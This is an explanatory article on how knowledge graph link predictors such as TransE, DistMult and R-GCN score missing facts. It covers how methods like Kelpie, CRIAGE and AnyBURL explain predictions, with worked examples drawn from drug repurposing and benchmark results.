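# Explaining the Predictions of Knowledge Graph Models to Domain Experts

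## How knowledge graph models predict missing facts, and what an explanation of one could be

A knowledge graph is a collection of facts, each of which links two entities by a named relation. Facts are usually written as triples of head, relation and tail, such as (insulin, treats, diabetes) or (France, located in, Europe). If the entities are drawn as points and the facts as labelled arrows between them, the collection forms a network, which is why it is called a graph. General-purpose graphs such as Freebase and Wikidata can hold millions of entities, while others cover a single field. In *Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs*, Nunes, Badreddine and Pesquita (2025) use Hetionet, among other graphs. Hetionet is a biomedical graph with more than 45,000 entities that combines 29 sources on subjects such as genes, compounds and diseases.

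All these graphs have gaps. In Freebase, over 70% of the people had no known place of birth and over 99% had no known ethnicity, according to counts cited in *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (Rossi, Firmani and colleagues, 2020). In medicine, a gap may be a clerical omission or something nobody has discovered yet. Link prediction is the task of inferring missing facts from the stored ones. Given an incomplete fact such as (drug X, treats, ?), a model scores every entity that could fill the blank and ranks them by score. Drug repurposing, the search for new uses of existing drugs, fits this format well because a hypothesis like (minoxidil, treats, hair loss) has the form of a fact.

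Suppose a small knowledge graph holds four facts: (drug X, binds, protein P), (protein P, associated with, disease Y), (drug X, resembles, drug Z) and (drug Z, treats, disease Y). A pharmacologist could argue that drug X treats disease Y by pointing to the protein or to the similar drug. A model that ranks Y first among the candidate diseases for X gives only a score. Whoever decides whether to test X in the laboratory will want to know what that score is based on, and researchers have tried to explain it with facts, rules, subgraphs or paths.

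### Scores from vectors

Most link predictors of the past decade are embedding models. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that stands for an entity or a relation. *Knowledge Graph Embeddings and Explainable AI* (Bianchi, Rossiello and colleagues, 2020) puts the usual length at 100 to 1,000 numbers. A fixed formula turns the three vectors of a fact into one score, and much of the difference between embedding models lies in this formula. The vectors start out random, and training adjusts them until the stored facts score better than made-up ones.

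In TransE, which Bordes, Usunier and colleagues introduced in 2013, a relation is a shift in space. The head's vector plus the relation's vector should land near the tail's vector, and the closer it lands, the more credible the fact. Suppose, with two coordinates instead of hundreds, that drug X sits at (1, 2) and "treats" is the shift (2, −1). The sum is (3, 1). A disease at (3, 1.5) lies at a distance of 0.5, if one adds up the differences in each coordinate, and a disease at (0, 4) at a distance of 6, so the first ranks above the second. (The real model also holds every entity vector to length 1, which these toy numbers ignore.)

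To train TransE, Bordes and colleagues pair each stored fact $(h, r, t)$ with a corrupted one $(h', r, t')$, in which a random entity has replaced the head or the tail. The quantity to minimise is the sum, over all such pairs, of

$$[\gamma + d(h + r, t) - d(h' + r, t')]_+$$

where $d$ is the distance, $\gamma$ is a margin, and the bracket counts as zero whenever its content is negative. With a margin of 1, a stored fact at distance 0.5 and a corrupted one at distance 6 give a negative number, so there is nothing to correct. Had the corrupted fact been at distance 1, the penalty would be 0.5, and training would move the vectors to pull the true fact together and push the false one apart.

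Some of these "false" triples may be true, because a fact can be missing from a knowledge graph without being untrue (the open-world assumption). For example, replacing the head of (drug Z, treats, disease Y) with drug X produces (drug X, treats, disease Y), which is the hypothesis of interest but is now used as a false example. This is a known drawback of the method, and the hope is that such errors average out.

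TransE has a more specific weakness with relations that link one head to many tails. If a drug treats five diseases, the head plus the relation is a single point, and all five diseases have to lie close to it. Yang, Yih and colleagues (2014), in *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases*, measured the effect on part of Freebase. For these relations, TransE ranked the correct tail among its top ten candidates in 17.4% of cases, compared with 46.7% for their own model, DistMult.

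DistMult multiplies where TransE adds. Its score is the sum of coordinate products:

$$f(h, r, t) = \sum_i h_i \, r_i \, t_i$$

Let the head be (1, 2), the relation (0.5, 1) and the tail (2, 1). The first coordinates give 1 × 0.5 × 2 = 1, the second give 2 × 1 × 1 = 2, and the score is their sum, 3. A different tail, (2, −1), scores 1 − 2 = −1 and ranks lower. The relation vector sets how much each coordinate counts, and a candidate scores high when its numbers agree in sign with the head's on the coordinates that count. Swapping head and tail doesn't change the score, so, as Rossi and colleagues point out, DistMult in effect treats every relation as symmetric. That matters most where both directions make sense and mean different things, as when one gene regulates another.

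The arithmetic shows that the second coordinate contributed 2 of the 3 points, but not what that coordinate represents. Nobody assigned it to "acts on the immune system" or "crosses the blood-brain barrier", and Bianchi and colleagues note that it can be hard to find a label in ordinary language for any component of such a vector. The formula also shows that a large positive value there cannot mean anything on its own. If we flip the sign of the second coordinate in every entity of the graph, each product $h_2 r_2 t_2$ stays the same because the two minus signs cancel. All scores are unchanged, yet every entity that was "high" on that coordinate is now "low". How the entities' vectors compare with each other also stays the same, and Bianchi and colleagues observe that similar entities tend to end up with similar vectors. This similarity gives an expert some information, but it falls well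 short of a reason for one prediction.

### Scores from neighbours

TransE and DistMult use the facts about drug X only during training, to learn its vector. A graph neural network (GNN) also uses them after training. It computes each entity's vector from those of its neighbours through message passing. In each round, called a layer, the network transforms the current vectors of an entity's neighbours, adds them up, and combines the sum with the entity's own vector. It does this for all entities at the same time.

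The standard version for graphs with many kinds of relation is the relational graph convolutional network, R-GCN, which Schlichtkrull, van den Berg and colleagues (2017) presented in *Modeling Relational Data with Graph Convolutional Networks*. Its layer formula is

$$x_i^{\text{new}} = \sigma\Big( W_{\text{self}}\, x_i + \sum_{r} \frac{1}{c_{i,r}} \sum_{j \in N_r(i)} W_r\, x_j \Big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector of entity $i$ before the layer, $x_i^{\text{new}}$ is its vector afterwards, and $N_r(i)$ is the set of its neighbours under relation $r$. Each layer has its own weights. The matrix $W_r$ contains the learned weights for relation $r$, so a message along "binds" is transformed differently from one along "resembles". The constant $c_{i,r}$ is often just the number of neighbours under $r$, which turns the inner sum into an average and keeps it from growing with the number of links. $W_{\text{self}}$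 transforms the entity's own previous vector, as $W_r$ does those of its neighbours. The function $\sigma$ typically replaces negative numbers with zero.

Suppose each entity has a single number, 2 for drug X, 4 for protein P and 3 for drug Z, and the weights are 0.5 for "binds", −1 for "resembles" and 1 for the entity itself. The new value for X is 0.5 × 4 − 1 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 1. Without the link to drug Z, it is 4. To explain a GNN's prediction, one can therefore remove a link at prediction time and see how the score changes. In embedding models such as TransE or DistMult, deleting a fact has no effect until one retrains the model.

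One layer reaches the direct neighbours, two layers reach their neighbours, and so on. Disease Y is two links away from drug X, so X's vector begins to reflect Y's neighbourhood at the second layer. R-GCN also adds a reversed copy of every relation, so messages can travel against the arrows. For link prediction, Schlichtkrull and colleagues use DistMult to score the pair from the final vectors. The score therefore still depends on unreadable coordinates, which now come from several rounds of mixing.

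The evidence that the extra machinery improves predictions is weaker than the original results suggested. Schlichtkrull and colleagues reported an improvement of 29.8% over plain DistMult on a standard benchmark drawn from Freebase. Four years later, *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks* (2021) re-examined the model and found that its link predictor was no longer competitive and took several days to train, while the best embedding models needed well under an hour. The paper still recommends R-GCN as one of the simplest models in its family and a good place to start. That simplicity also makes it convenient to study. Newer work has moved towards pretraining one model and applying it to many graphs. *KGPFN* (2026) compares several such models on 57 knowledge graphs. In 23 of these, new entities and new relations appear at test time, so storing one vector per entity would be of no use.

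### Measuring the predictions

To test a link predictor, researchers hide some known facts, train on the rest, and ask the model to fill in one end of each hidden fact. The rank of the correct answer is one plus the number of entities that score higher:

$$\text{rank}(h, r, t) = 1 + |\{e : f(h, r, e) > f(h, r, t),\ (h, r, e) \notin G\}|$$

The last condition leaves out entities that already form a known fact in the graph $G$. If drug X has three recorded uses and the model places the hidden one third, behind the other two, it has made no mistake, so the hidden use gets rank 1. Bordes and colleagues proposed this filtered setting alongside the raw one, and it is now common practice.

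Nearly every paper reports two summary figures. The mean reciprocal rank, MRR, is the average of 1/rank over all test predictions. Hits@k is the share of predictions whose rank is k or better. The two can favor different models. *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Moon, Kang and Ko, 2026) gives the example of one model with ranks 1, 2 and 50 and another with ranks 2, 2 and 5. The first has the better MRR, 0.51 against 0.40, because MRR gives so much weight to a first place. But the second has the better Hits@5, since all three of its answers make the top five and only two of the first model's do. A laboratory that can test five candidates would prefer the second model.

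On Hetionet, Nunes and colleagues list these results for the three models, which they take from earlier work by Liu and others:

| Model | Hits@1 | Hits@10 | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.099 | 0.444 | 0.205 |
| DistMult | 0.185 | 0.510 | 0.287 |
| R-GCN | 0.026 | 0.272 | 0.135 |

Even DistMult put the right answer first in fewer than one case in five, and left it out of the top ten about half the time. Results on other medical graphs are similar. *Interpretable candidate drug prioritization and explanation framework across-medical knowledge graphs* (Zhou and Yang, 2026) tested TransE, DistMult and two later embedding models on a graph of 245,235 entities centred on type 2 diabetes. The best was ComplEx, which extends DistMult to complex numbers so that it can tell a relation from its reverse. It had an MRR of 0.213 and a Hits@10 of 0.418. *A case-based explainable graph neural network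 framework for mechanistic drug repositioning* used R-GCN with DistMult as a baseline for recovering approved uses of drugs, and this baseline reached a Hits@10 of 0.349. An expert using such a model gets a list in which most entries are probably wrong, and needs a way to sort them.

The averages also don't show which facts the models predict well. Moon and colleagues found that two well-known models were much more accurate on facts about popular entities, meaning those that occur in many facts, than on facts about obscure ones. People who look for new drugs often care about obscure entities, such as rare diseases and little-studied genes. A model might rank disease Y high for drug X mostly because Y occurs in so many facts in the graph. A good explanation should reveal this, since the score alone would not.

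### What an explanation could be

The word "explanation" covers several different things in this literature, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

Researchers call an explanation local if it concerns one prediction and global if it concerns a whole model. "The model ranks Y high for X because X resembles Z, which treats Y" is a local explanation, whereas "The model tends to predict *treats* wherever a similar drug already has that use" is global. A clinician assessing one candidate will usually ask for a local explanation, while someone deciding whether to install the system may get more from a global one.

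A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure run after training, such as a program that deletes facts about drug X, retrains the model and records which deletion weakened the prediction most. A built-in explanation is produced by the model itself as it makes the prediction, as when a model gets from X to Y by following a path of stored facts and outputs that path. Schramm, Wehner and Schmid (2024), in *Comprehensible Artificial Intelligence on Knowledge Graphs*, consider this the main division in the field. They say that built-in explanations match the model's own decision process, while for a procedure outside the model "faithfulness is not guaranteed".

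Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that built-in interpretability is a claim that must be tested like any other. Their example is attention, a mechanism in language models that assigns a weight to each part of the input. Many researchers took those weights to show what had mattered, until experiments cast doubt on that reading. The same caution seems right for knowledge graphs. A model that walks from X to Y shows its steps, but a neural network chose each step, and the reasons for the choice are again in unlabeled numbers.

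Jacovi and Goldberg, writing about language processing, distinguish between faithful and plausible explanations, and this distinction is the most important one here. An explanation is faithful if it reports what the prediction depended on, and plausible if it convinces a human reader. Suppose the model ranks Y high for X solely because drug Z treats Y and X resembles Z. A faithful explanation would name that resemblance. An explanation that shows the chain through protein P may be more plausible, since a pharmacologist will recognise a mechanism in it, but it is unfaithful because the model did not rely on that chain.

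Asking experts whether they like an explanation cannot establish that it is faithful, because experts who need an explanation cannot see how the model works. Showing that people make better decisions with the explanation does not establish this either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions that come with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

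How much this matters depends on what the expert wants the explanation for. If the chain through protein P suggests an experiment worth doing, it may have value whether or not the model used it. If the expert takes the chain as a reason to trust the score, a plausible but unfaithful explanation is especially harmful because it gives them unjustified confidence in the model. TxGNN, a drug-repurposing model, shows clinicians paths through a medical graph, which they could use for either purpose. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so they prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

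The remaining pair, necessary and sufficient explanations, concerns how a prediction depends on facts. In *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions*, Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues (2025) define a necessary explanation as the smallest set of training facts whose removal, followed by retraining, worsens the rank of the prediction the most. A sufficient explanation is the smallest set that, when the model trains on it alone, keeps the rank close to what it was. In the example graph, suppose that either route from X to Y, through the protein or through the similar drug, is enough to keep Y in first place. Then each route's two facts are a sufficient explanation, but no single fact is necessary, because the other route would still keep Y first. Lowering Y's rank requires breaking both routes, for instance by deleting (drug X, binds, protein P) and (drug X, resembles,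 drug Z). An expert who hears that the protein fact is "not necessary" could easily conclude, wrongly, that it is irrelevant.

Under this definition, an explanation should be short and have a large effect, but these goals conflict. Lonardi and colleagues describe a prediction that drops from rank 1 to rank 16 when one fact is removed and to rank 31 when two are removed. Neither set is simply better, because the two-fact set has a larger effect but gives the reader more to take in.

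Both definitions are also hard to apply directly. Retraining a model for every candidate set takes a lot of compute, so most methods estimate the effect instead, and the explanation is only as accurate as the estimate. Sufficiency is even harder to test, because an embedding model can hardly learn meaningful vectors from only two or three facts. Kelpie, a post-hoc method for embedding models, avoids this problem by copying the facts onto other entities and checking whether the prediction improves for them too. This is workable, but it tests a somewhat different property.

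Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only the model and the data behind it. If deleting (drug X, binds, protein P) drops disease Y from first place to sixteenth, the model's ranking depends on that fact, but the binding may have no influence on the disease. The stored fact may even be wrong, and the explanation would be no less faithful. Lonardi and colleagues state that such explanations "do not reveal real-world causal relationships". Nunes and colleagues hope for explanations that give scientific grounds for a prediction, but they too describe the relation between explaining an algorithm's output and explaining a natural phenomenon as still debated. Finding out whether drug X helps people with disease Y still requires laboratory and clinical studies.

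## Which training facts a prediction depends on: Kelpie and its rivals

Kelpie, introduced in *Explaining Link Prediction Systems based on Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Rossi, Firmani and colleagues, 2022), explains a prediction with up to four training facts and works with any embedding model. An entity with only 20 facts has 6,195 different sets of one to four facts, so retraining the model for each set would take too many runs. Kelpie replaces these runs with much smaller ones.

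### How Kelpie chooses its facts

To explain the prediction (Barack Obama, nationality, USA), the running example of Rossi and colleagues, Kelpie considers only training facts that mention the head, Obama. When the head is the missing part, it considers facts that mention the tail instead. Well-known entities can have thousands of facts, so a filter sorts them by how many links separate the other entity in the fact from the USA. (Obama, president of, USA) has distance 0. (Obama, born in, Honolulu) has distance 1, because a stored fact connects Honolulu to the USA, and (Bill Gates, supported, Obama) has distance 2, through Gates's birthplace, Seattle. In the main experiments, Kelpie kept the 20 closest facts.

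Closeness in the graph is a rough guide to relevance. In *Explanation of Link Predictions on Knowledge Graphs via Levelwise Filtering*, Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi (2024) describe a graph in which both Obama and the United States "signed" Obamacare. The law is as close to the United States as Honolulu is, but only Honolulu has much to do with nationality. They changed the filter to favour entities of similar types, grouped similar facts together to shorten the search, and report better explanations. However, Rossi and colleagues had already tried preferring entities of the same type as the tail and found that it made little difference.

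Kelpie then estimates what would have happened without a given set of facts. It adds a new entity to the trained model, a copy of Obama that has all of Obama's facts except the ones in question. The copy starts with a random vector, and Kelpie trains only that vector while the rest of the model stays frozen. This takes little time, since one vector has to fit a few dozen facts instead of thousands of vectors having to fit the whole graph. Even a copy with every fact intact behaves slightly differently from the original, so Kelpie trains a complete copy as well and uses it as a control. The relevance of a candidate set $X$ is the difference in rank between the two:

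$$\text{relevance}(X) = \text{rank}(\text{copy without } X) - \text{rank}(\text{complete copy})$$

If the USA ranks first among nationalities for the complete copy and seventh for the reduced one, the relevance is 6. The estimate leaves out the effects a full retraining would have on other vectors. Retraining without (Obama, president of, USA) would also shift the vectors of the USA and "president of", which would in turn shift those of other entities.

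The last step combines facts. Kelpie tries single facts first and stops if the relevance of one exceeds a threshold, which Rossi and colleagues usually set at 5. Otherwise it tries pairs, then sets of three and four. To avoid training a copy for every combination, it sorts the combinations by the average relevance of their individual facts and tests the highest-ranked first. As the results get worse, it becomes more likely to move to the next size. For example, when the current relevance is 30% of the best found so far, it moves on with a probability of 70%. If no set passes the threshold, Kelpie returns the best one it has found, so an expert may receive four facts whose combined relevance is too low to pass.

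The search usually needs a few dozen to a few hundred copies. SHAP, a general explanation method based on game theory, needed hundreds of thousands for the same predictions. Kelpie produces most explanations in seconds or minutes, but evaluating it takes much longer. The full set of end-to-end tests would have run for more than four months, so Kondylakis, in *Reproducibility Report for ACM SIGMOD 2022 Paper*, repeated only a selection of the experiments and got similar results.

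Some explanations are informative because they look wrong. In YAGO3-10, a graph with many football players, Kelpie explained players' predicted birthplaces by their teams. The model predicted that Gabriel Gómez was born in Panama City because he played for Tauro F.C., and when Rossi and colleagues added such facts to other people, their predicted birthplaces changed too. This shows that the model guesses birthplaces from football clubs, which is a good reason to distrust its birthplace predictions for people who play for foreign teams.

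Rossi and colleagues also showed 36 predictions with their explanations to 44 people, most of them outside computer science. The participants correctly identified the effect of removing or adding the facts in 84.9% of cases. They rated ComplEx's reliability at 7.1 out of 10 and TransE's at 5.6. These ratings measure how plausible the explanations seemed. All 36 predictions were correct, so the study could not test whether an explanation helps people notice a wrong one.

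### Cheaper estimates

Kelpie's rivals in these tests do no training. The methods also differ in which facts they consider. In the small graph from the opening section, two routes support the prediction (drug X, treats, disease Y), one through protein P and one through the similar drug Z. Kelpie considers the facts that mention drug X, which are that X binds P and that X resembles Z. *Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications* (Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh, 2019) introduced CRIAGE, which considers the facts that end at disease Y, which are that P is associated with Y and that Z treats Y. Because the two sets share no facts, the two methods cannot return the same explanation here, whatever the model has learned.

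CRIAGE estimates how far the tail's vector would move if one of its facts disappeared, and what that would do to the score. In DistMult, the score is the product of the tail's vector with a vector $z$, which results from multiplying head and relation coordinate by coordinate. Let $z'$ be the same product for the fact to remove, and $\varphi$ the probability that the model assigns to that fact. The estimated change in the score is

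$$-(1-\varphi)\; z\, M^{-1} z'^{\top}$$

where the matrix $M$ describes how firmly the training data hold the tail's vector in place. Suppose that $\varphi$ is 0.8, $z$ is (1, 2), and $M$ simply doubles every vector, so that $M^{-1}$ halves it. A fact with $z'$ = (2, 1) then changes the score by −0.2 × (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.5) = −0.4. A fact with $z'$ = (2, −1) changes it by nothing. Roughly speaking, a fact counts for more if it pulls the tail's vector in the direction that the prediction needs, and for less if the tail has a lot of other evidence holding it in place.

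The derivation assumes that the vectors of the head and the relation do not change. Pezeshkpour and colleagues removed each neighbouring fact in turn and retrained the model on two very small graphs, Nations with 14 entities and Kinship with 104, and they report that their estimates matched the results accurately. The simpler method of ranking facts by the model's confidence in them had almost no correlation with their true influence. CRIAGE has done much worse on larger graphs, as the tests below show. One likely reason is that popular tails, such as countries, occur in so many facts that deleting one fact hardly changes their vectors.

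Data Poisoning, a 2019 method by Zhang and others, again looks at facts about the head. It nudges the head's vector in the direction that lowers the predicted score fastest, then picks the fact whose own score falls most. Take the DistMult example from the opening section, with drug X at (1, 2), "treats" at (0.5, 1) and a disease at (2, 1), which gives a score of 3. Lowering both coordinates of drug X by 0.1 reduces the score to 2.8. Suppose the relation and tail vectors of "drug X binds protein P" multiply to (2, 1), and those of "drug X resembles drug Z" multiply to (1, −1). The same nudge lowers the protein fact's score from 4 to 3.7 and leaves the other fact's score at −1. Data Poisoning would pick the protein fact, because it assumes that facts whose scores fall under the same nudge supported the prediction during training. Rossi and colleagues point out that this works best for models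 with simple formulas, such as ComplEx and TransE. In ConvE, which passes the vectors through neural network layers, the direction that lowers the score fastest changes from point to point, so a nudge of fixed size is less reliable.

The AnyBURL explainer, by Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt, uses rules learned from the graph instead of the embedding model's vectors. As Lonardi and colleagues describe it, the program AnyBURL samples paths from the graph and turns them into rules, such as "if X lives in A and the language of A is Y, then X speaks Y". A rule's confidence is the share of cases in which its conclusion holds. If the rule applies to 100 people and 80 of them speak the language, its confidence is 0.8. To explain a prediction, the method finds a high-confidence rule that leads to it and returns a fact from that rule that involves the prediction's head or tail. This fact shows why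 a rule learner would make the prediction, but ComplEx may not rely on it. One can test whether it does by deleting the fact.

Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods*, found that very simple estimates of a fact's influence can work well when only one fact is removed. They represented each fact by the list of products that DistMult would add up to score it, and removed the training fact whose list most resembled that of the prediction. Across four embedding models, such comparisons lowered the targeted predictions about as effectively as influence functions, a statistical technique that takes much more computation to estimate the effect of a training example. The paper is about attacks, but its methods are also relevant to explanation, because the fact an attacker would delete to suppress a prediction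 is also the one that best explains it.

### Fifty predictions after removal

Since these methods return explanations of different lengths, comparing their effects alone would favour the longer ones. Lonardi and colleagues therefore judge a set of facts $X$ by its length together with the rank change it causes:

$$\Psi(X) = R_{\theta'}(s, r, o) - R_{\theta}(s, r, o)$$

Here $R_{\theta}$ is the rank of the prediction under the original model and $R_{\theta'}$ is its rank after removing $X$ and retraining. One explanation beats another only if it is at least as good on both criteria and better on one.

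For their test, they trained ComplEx on FB15k-237, a part of Freebase with 14,541 entities and 310,116 facts. They drew 50 test facts at random from those the model ranked first, and had each method explain all 50. For each method, they then removed all its explanations together and retrained ComplEx once. They ran Kelpie twice, the second time with a limit of one fact.

| Method | Facts per explanation | Mean rank change | MRR | Still in first place |
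|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelpie | 3.92 | 0.58 | 0.821 | 72% |
| Data Poisoning | 1 | 0.30 | 0.890 | 80% |
| Kelpie, one fact | 1 | 0.28 | 0.882 | 78% |
| AnyBURL explainer | 1 | 0.16 | 0.927 | 86% |
| CRIAGE | 1 | 0.14 | 0.973 | 96% |

A lower MRR and a smaller share of predictions in first place indicate better explanations, because removing facts that a prediction needs should lower its rank. Kelpie had the largest effect, but its explanations were almost four times as long as those of the single-fact methods. After Kelpie's facts were removed, 36 of the 50 predictions still ranked first, and the other 14 fell by a total of 29 places, or about two each. Among the single-fact methods, Data Poisoning had the largest mean rank change.

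Redundant evidence probably accounts for part of this. Rossi and colleagues give an example from YAGO3-10, where the model predicted that Penarth is in Wales. CRIAGE and Data Poisoning explained the prediction with the fact that Penarth is in South Wales, but removing that fact changed nothing, because the graph also places Penarth in Glamorgan and in the Vale of Glamorgan. Kelpie found all three facts, and without them the model no longer made the prediction. If the graph had contained five or six such facts, Kelpie's limit of four facts would have been too low. In the test on FB15k-237, explanations averaged 3.92 facts, so at least 46 of the 50 had the full four and the search nearly always reached the limit. Rossi and colleagues set the limit because longer explanations had rarely added much in their experiments, but that may not hold for every graph.

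Kelpie's search order also handles redundant evidence poorly. When either of two facts is enough to keep disease Y in first place, each has a relevance of zero. Their average is then zero too, so Kelpie gives the pair no priority over two irrelevant facts, even though removing both would move Y out of first place. Rossi and colleagues found that the average is usually a good guide to a combination's true relevance, but pairs like this would be exceptions.

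For other predictions, the head's facts may hardly matter. All the methods that Rossi and colleagues tested had less effect on FB15k-237 than on other graphs, which they attribute to biases that make some of its entities easy to predict regardless of the training facts. If most people whose nationality is recorded in a graph are American, a model can rank the USA first for almost anyone. Deleting facts about Obama will not change that, and a list of those facts cannot show the imbalance.

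Some removals may also have weakened a prediction without moving it from first place. Rank changes only when another entity scores higher, so a prediction with a wide lead can lose much of its score and remain first. An expert can't tell these cases apart from the facts alone, because Kelpie returns four facts whether the prediction collapses without them or keeps its rank. The estimated relevance ought to appear next to the facts.

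The original Kelpie paper reports much larger effects for the same model and graph. In its test of 100 predictions, removing the facts Kelpie chose pushed 59% out of first place, compared with 28% in the later test. The figures for the other methods were also lower in the later test, falling from 44% to 22% for single-fact Kelpie, from 34% to 20% for Data Poisoning and from 9% to 4% for CRIAGE. Kondylakis repeated the original experiment and got similar numbers. The gap is too wide for the choice of predictions alone to explain, and the training settings are a more likely cause. Lonardi and colleagues saw the model's error on held-out facts rise during training with the original settings, so they chose new ones. The resulting model was slightly less accurate, with a Hits@1 of 0.227 instead of 0.271. The original model may have memorised individual facts more closely, so that removing them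 had a larger effect. Neither paper tests this, but how "necessary" an explanation turns out to be seems to depend heavily on how the model was trained.

### What the scores hide

Data Poisoning and single-fact Kelpie change places in the table depending on which column one reads. Data Poisoning has the larger mean rank change, but single-fact Kelpie has the lower MRR and dislodged one more prediction. Lonardi and colleagues use a small example to show how such conflicts arise. Two predictions both have rank 2, and three explanation methods, here called A, B and C, each remove some facts:

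| Method | Ranks after removal | Total rank change | MRR | Still in the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 and 8 | 6 | 0.31 | 1 |
| B | 3 and 3 | 2 | 0.33 | 0 |
| C | 2 and 4 | 2 | 0.38 | 1 |

MRR puts B ahead of C, although both moved the predictions by two places in total, because it gives extra weight to the top ranks. Moving from rank 2 to rank 3 lowers the reciprocal rank by 0.17, while moving from 3 to 4 lowers it by only 0.08. MRR also puts A ahead of B, although A left one of the two predictions untouched and B moved both. Hits@2 shows that difference, but Hits@1 and Hits@10 do not, since no prediction started in first place and all of them remain in the top ten.

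The weighting makes sense for a link predictor, where first place matters most, but it is harder to justify for an explanation, because the size of the effect then depends on the prediction's starting rank. A fall from first to second place lowers the score by 0.5, about as much as a fall from second place to the bottom. Lonardi and colleagues suggest reporting the mean rank change together with the length of the explanation, or testing only predictions that start from the same rank, as they did with the 50 they tested.

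The mean rank change has its own weakness, because one large fall can dominate it. CRIAGE and the AnyBURL explainer have almost the same mean in the test, at 0.14 and 0.16. But CRIAGE dislodged only two predictions, and the reported averages fit only if one fell to second place and the other to seventh. AnyBURL dislodged seven, of which six must have fallen to second place and one to third. An expert who wants explanations that work for most predictions would prefer AnyBURL. Lonardi and colleagues therefore also plot the rank of every prediction separately.

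*LinkLogic* (2024) evaluates explanations differently, offering a benchmark of family relationships from Freebase. People know what a good explanation looks like for these relationships. For instance, if we know who someone's sister's mother is, it is sensible to predict the same mother for that person. This benchmark avoids the problems with ranks, but it rewards explanations for being plausible. If the model relied on a shared surname instead, a faithful explanation would score lower.

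### Sufficient explanations that stop after one link

Kelpie also produces sufficient explanations, using the substitute test that the opening section mentioned. It draws ten random entities for which the model does not make the prediction, gives each of them the candidate facts, and measures how far the predicted tail rises. Xi Jinping, for example, might receive the fact (Xi Jinping, president of, USA), and if the model then predicts American nationality for him, the fact has "converted" him. The score for each entity is the share of the possible improvement:

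$$\frac{\text{rank before} - \text{rank after}}{\text{rank before} - 1}$$

If the USA rises from rank 41 to rank 5 for an entity, that entity scores 36/40, or 0.9. Kelpie accepts a set of facts once the average over the ten entities reaches about 0.9. With ComplEx, the facts it found converted 86% of the entities on YAGO3-10 and 38% on FB15k-237 after full retraining.

Lonardi and colleagues show that this procedure leaves out relevant facts that don't mention the entity being explained. Suppose a graph connects Paris to Europe through a chain of three facts: Paris is located in Île-de-France, Île-de-France in France, and France in Europe. The model predicts (Paris, city in, Europe). The whole chain is a sufficient explanation in the ordinary sense. But Kelpie can only transfer facts that mention Paris, because it has to replace Paris with another entity, such as Los Angeles. It therefore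 returns only (Paris, located in, Île-de-France). Once Los Angeles has the same link, the rest of the chain, which is already in the graph, also supports the prediction, but the explanation doesn't include it.

Most readers can fill in the missing steps from Île-de-France to Europe, but a pharmacologist who reads only that drug X binds protein P may not know what connects P to disease Y. That connection may be the most doubtful part of the argument. Methods that work with whole paths, such as eXpath, can show this connection. The test also depends on which ten entities Kelpie draws, less than 0.1% of those in FB15k-237.

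### Retraining with nothing removed

All the removal tests described here compare a model with a retrained version of itself and attribute the difference to the missing facts. But two training runs on identical data also differ. Random numbers determine the initial vectors, the order of the training facts, the choice of false examples, and which parts of the model are switched off at each step by dropout, a common training technique. Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026), in *Link Prediction or Perdition*, measured the effect of this randomness. They trained seven models, including TransE, DistMult, ComplEx and R-GCN, on up to three graphs, and repeated each combination with five random seeds, the numbers that fix all the random choices in a run.

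The models' MRR, the usual measure, barely changed across the five runs. For ComplEx on FB15k-237, it was 0.315 with a standard deviation of 0.001. The individual predictions varied much more. For most combinations of model and graph, two runs agreed on the top entity for only about 60% of the queries or fewer. With RotatE, which treats relations as rotations, two runs on FB15k-237 shared on average 4.3 of their top ten entities. For nearly a quarter of the queries, no entity appeared in the top ten of all five runs, and only 54 of 40,932 queries had the same top ten every time. TransE was much steadier, with two runs agreeing on the top entity for at least 80% of the queries.

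Changing only one source of randomness, such as the order of the facts, caused about as much disagreement as changing all of them. So did training on a different type of graphics card with every seed fixed. Well-tuned models were not reliably more stable than mediocre ones. When Méroué and colleagues combined five trained models by voting, the results agreed more often but still differed considerably. The vectors also varied, and two runs of DistMult on FB15k-237 agreed on only 5.6 of an entity's ten nearest neighbours. An expert who looks up the drugs closest to drug X will therefore get a partly different list from each run. Before asking why the model ranks a disease first, it makes sense to check whether it still does so when trained with another seed.

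This instability also biases the removal tests. They use predictions that start in first place and can only stay there or fall, so any random change in rank looks like an effect of the removed facts. Kelpie controls for this during its search by comparing each reduced copy with a complete one. The final tests have no such control. Rossi and colleagues compare the retrained model with the original, and Lonardi and colleagues report no run in which they retrained with nothing removed.

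Méroué and colleagues counted all test queries, most of which embedding models get wrong. The runs may well disagree mainly about which wrong answer comes first, and they mostly agreed on whether the correct answer belongs in the top ten. The 50 predictions in the later Kelpie test were all correct, so they probably rest on stronger evidence than the average query. We therefore can't conclude that about 40% of them would have lost first place anyway.

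After retraining without CRIAGE's facts, the model still ranked 48 of the 50 predictions first, so random variation from retraining can hardly have displaced many in that run. The 14 that fell without Kelpie's facts therefore look like a real effect. The two that fell without CRIAGE's facts could be chance. With only one retraining per method, it is hard to say how many of the seven that fell without AnyBURL's facts did so because of the removal.

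Other models may be noisier. When Rossi and colleagues tested ConvE on FB15k-237, removing the facts chosen by single-fact Kelpie, Data Poisoning or CRIAGE displaced exactly 29% of the predictions from first place in each case, although the three methods select facts in quite different ways. This may be a coincidence, or retraining ConvE may displace about that many predictions whatever is removed. In the latter case, only 14 of the 43 percentage points that full Kelpie achieved there would be due to its explanations. Retraining a few times with nothing removed, and a few times with random facts about the same heads removed, would settle the matter. This would take a handful of extra runs per model, which is little compared with the four months of computing that the full set of Kelpie experiments requires.

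## Turning learned vectors into rules, examples and analogies: KGEPrisma and eXpath

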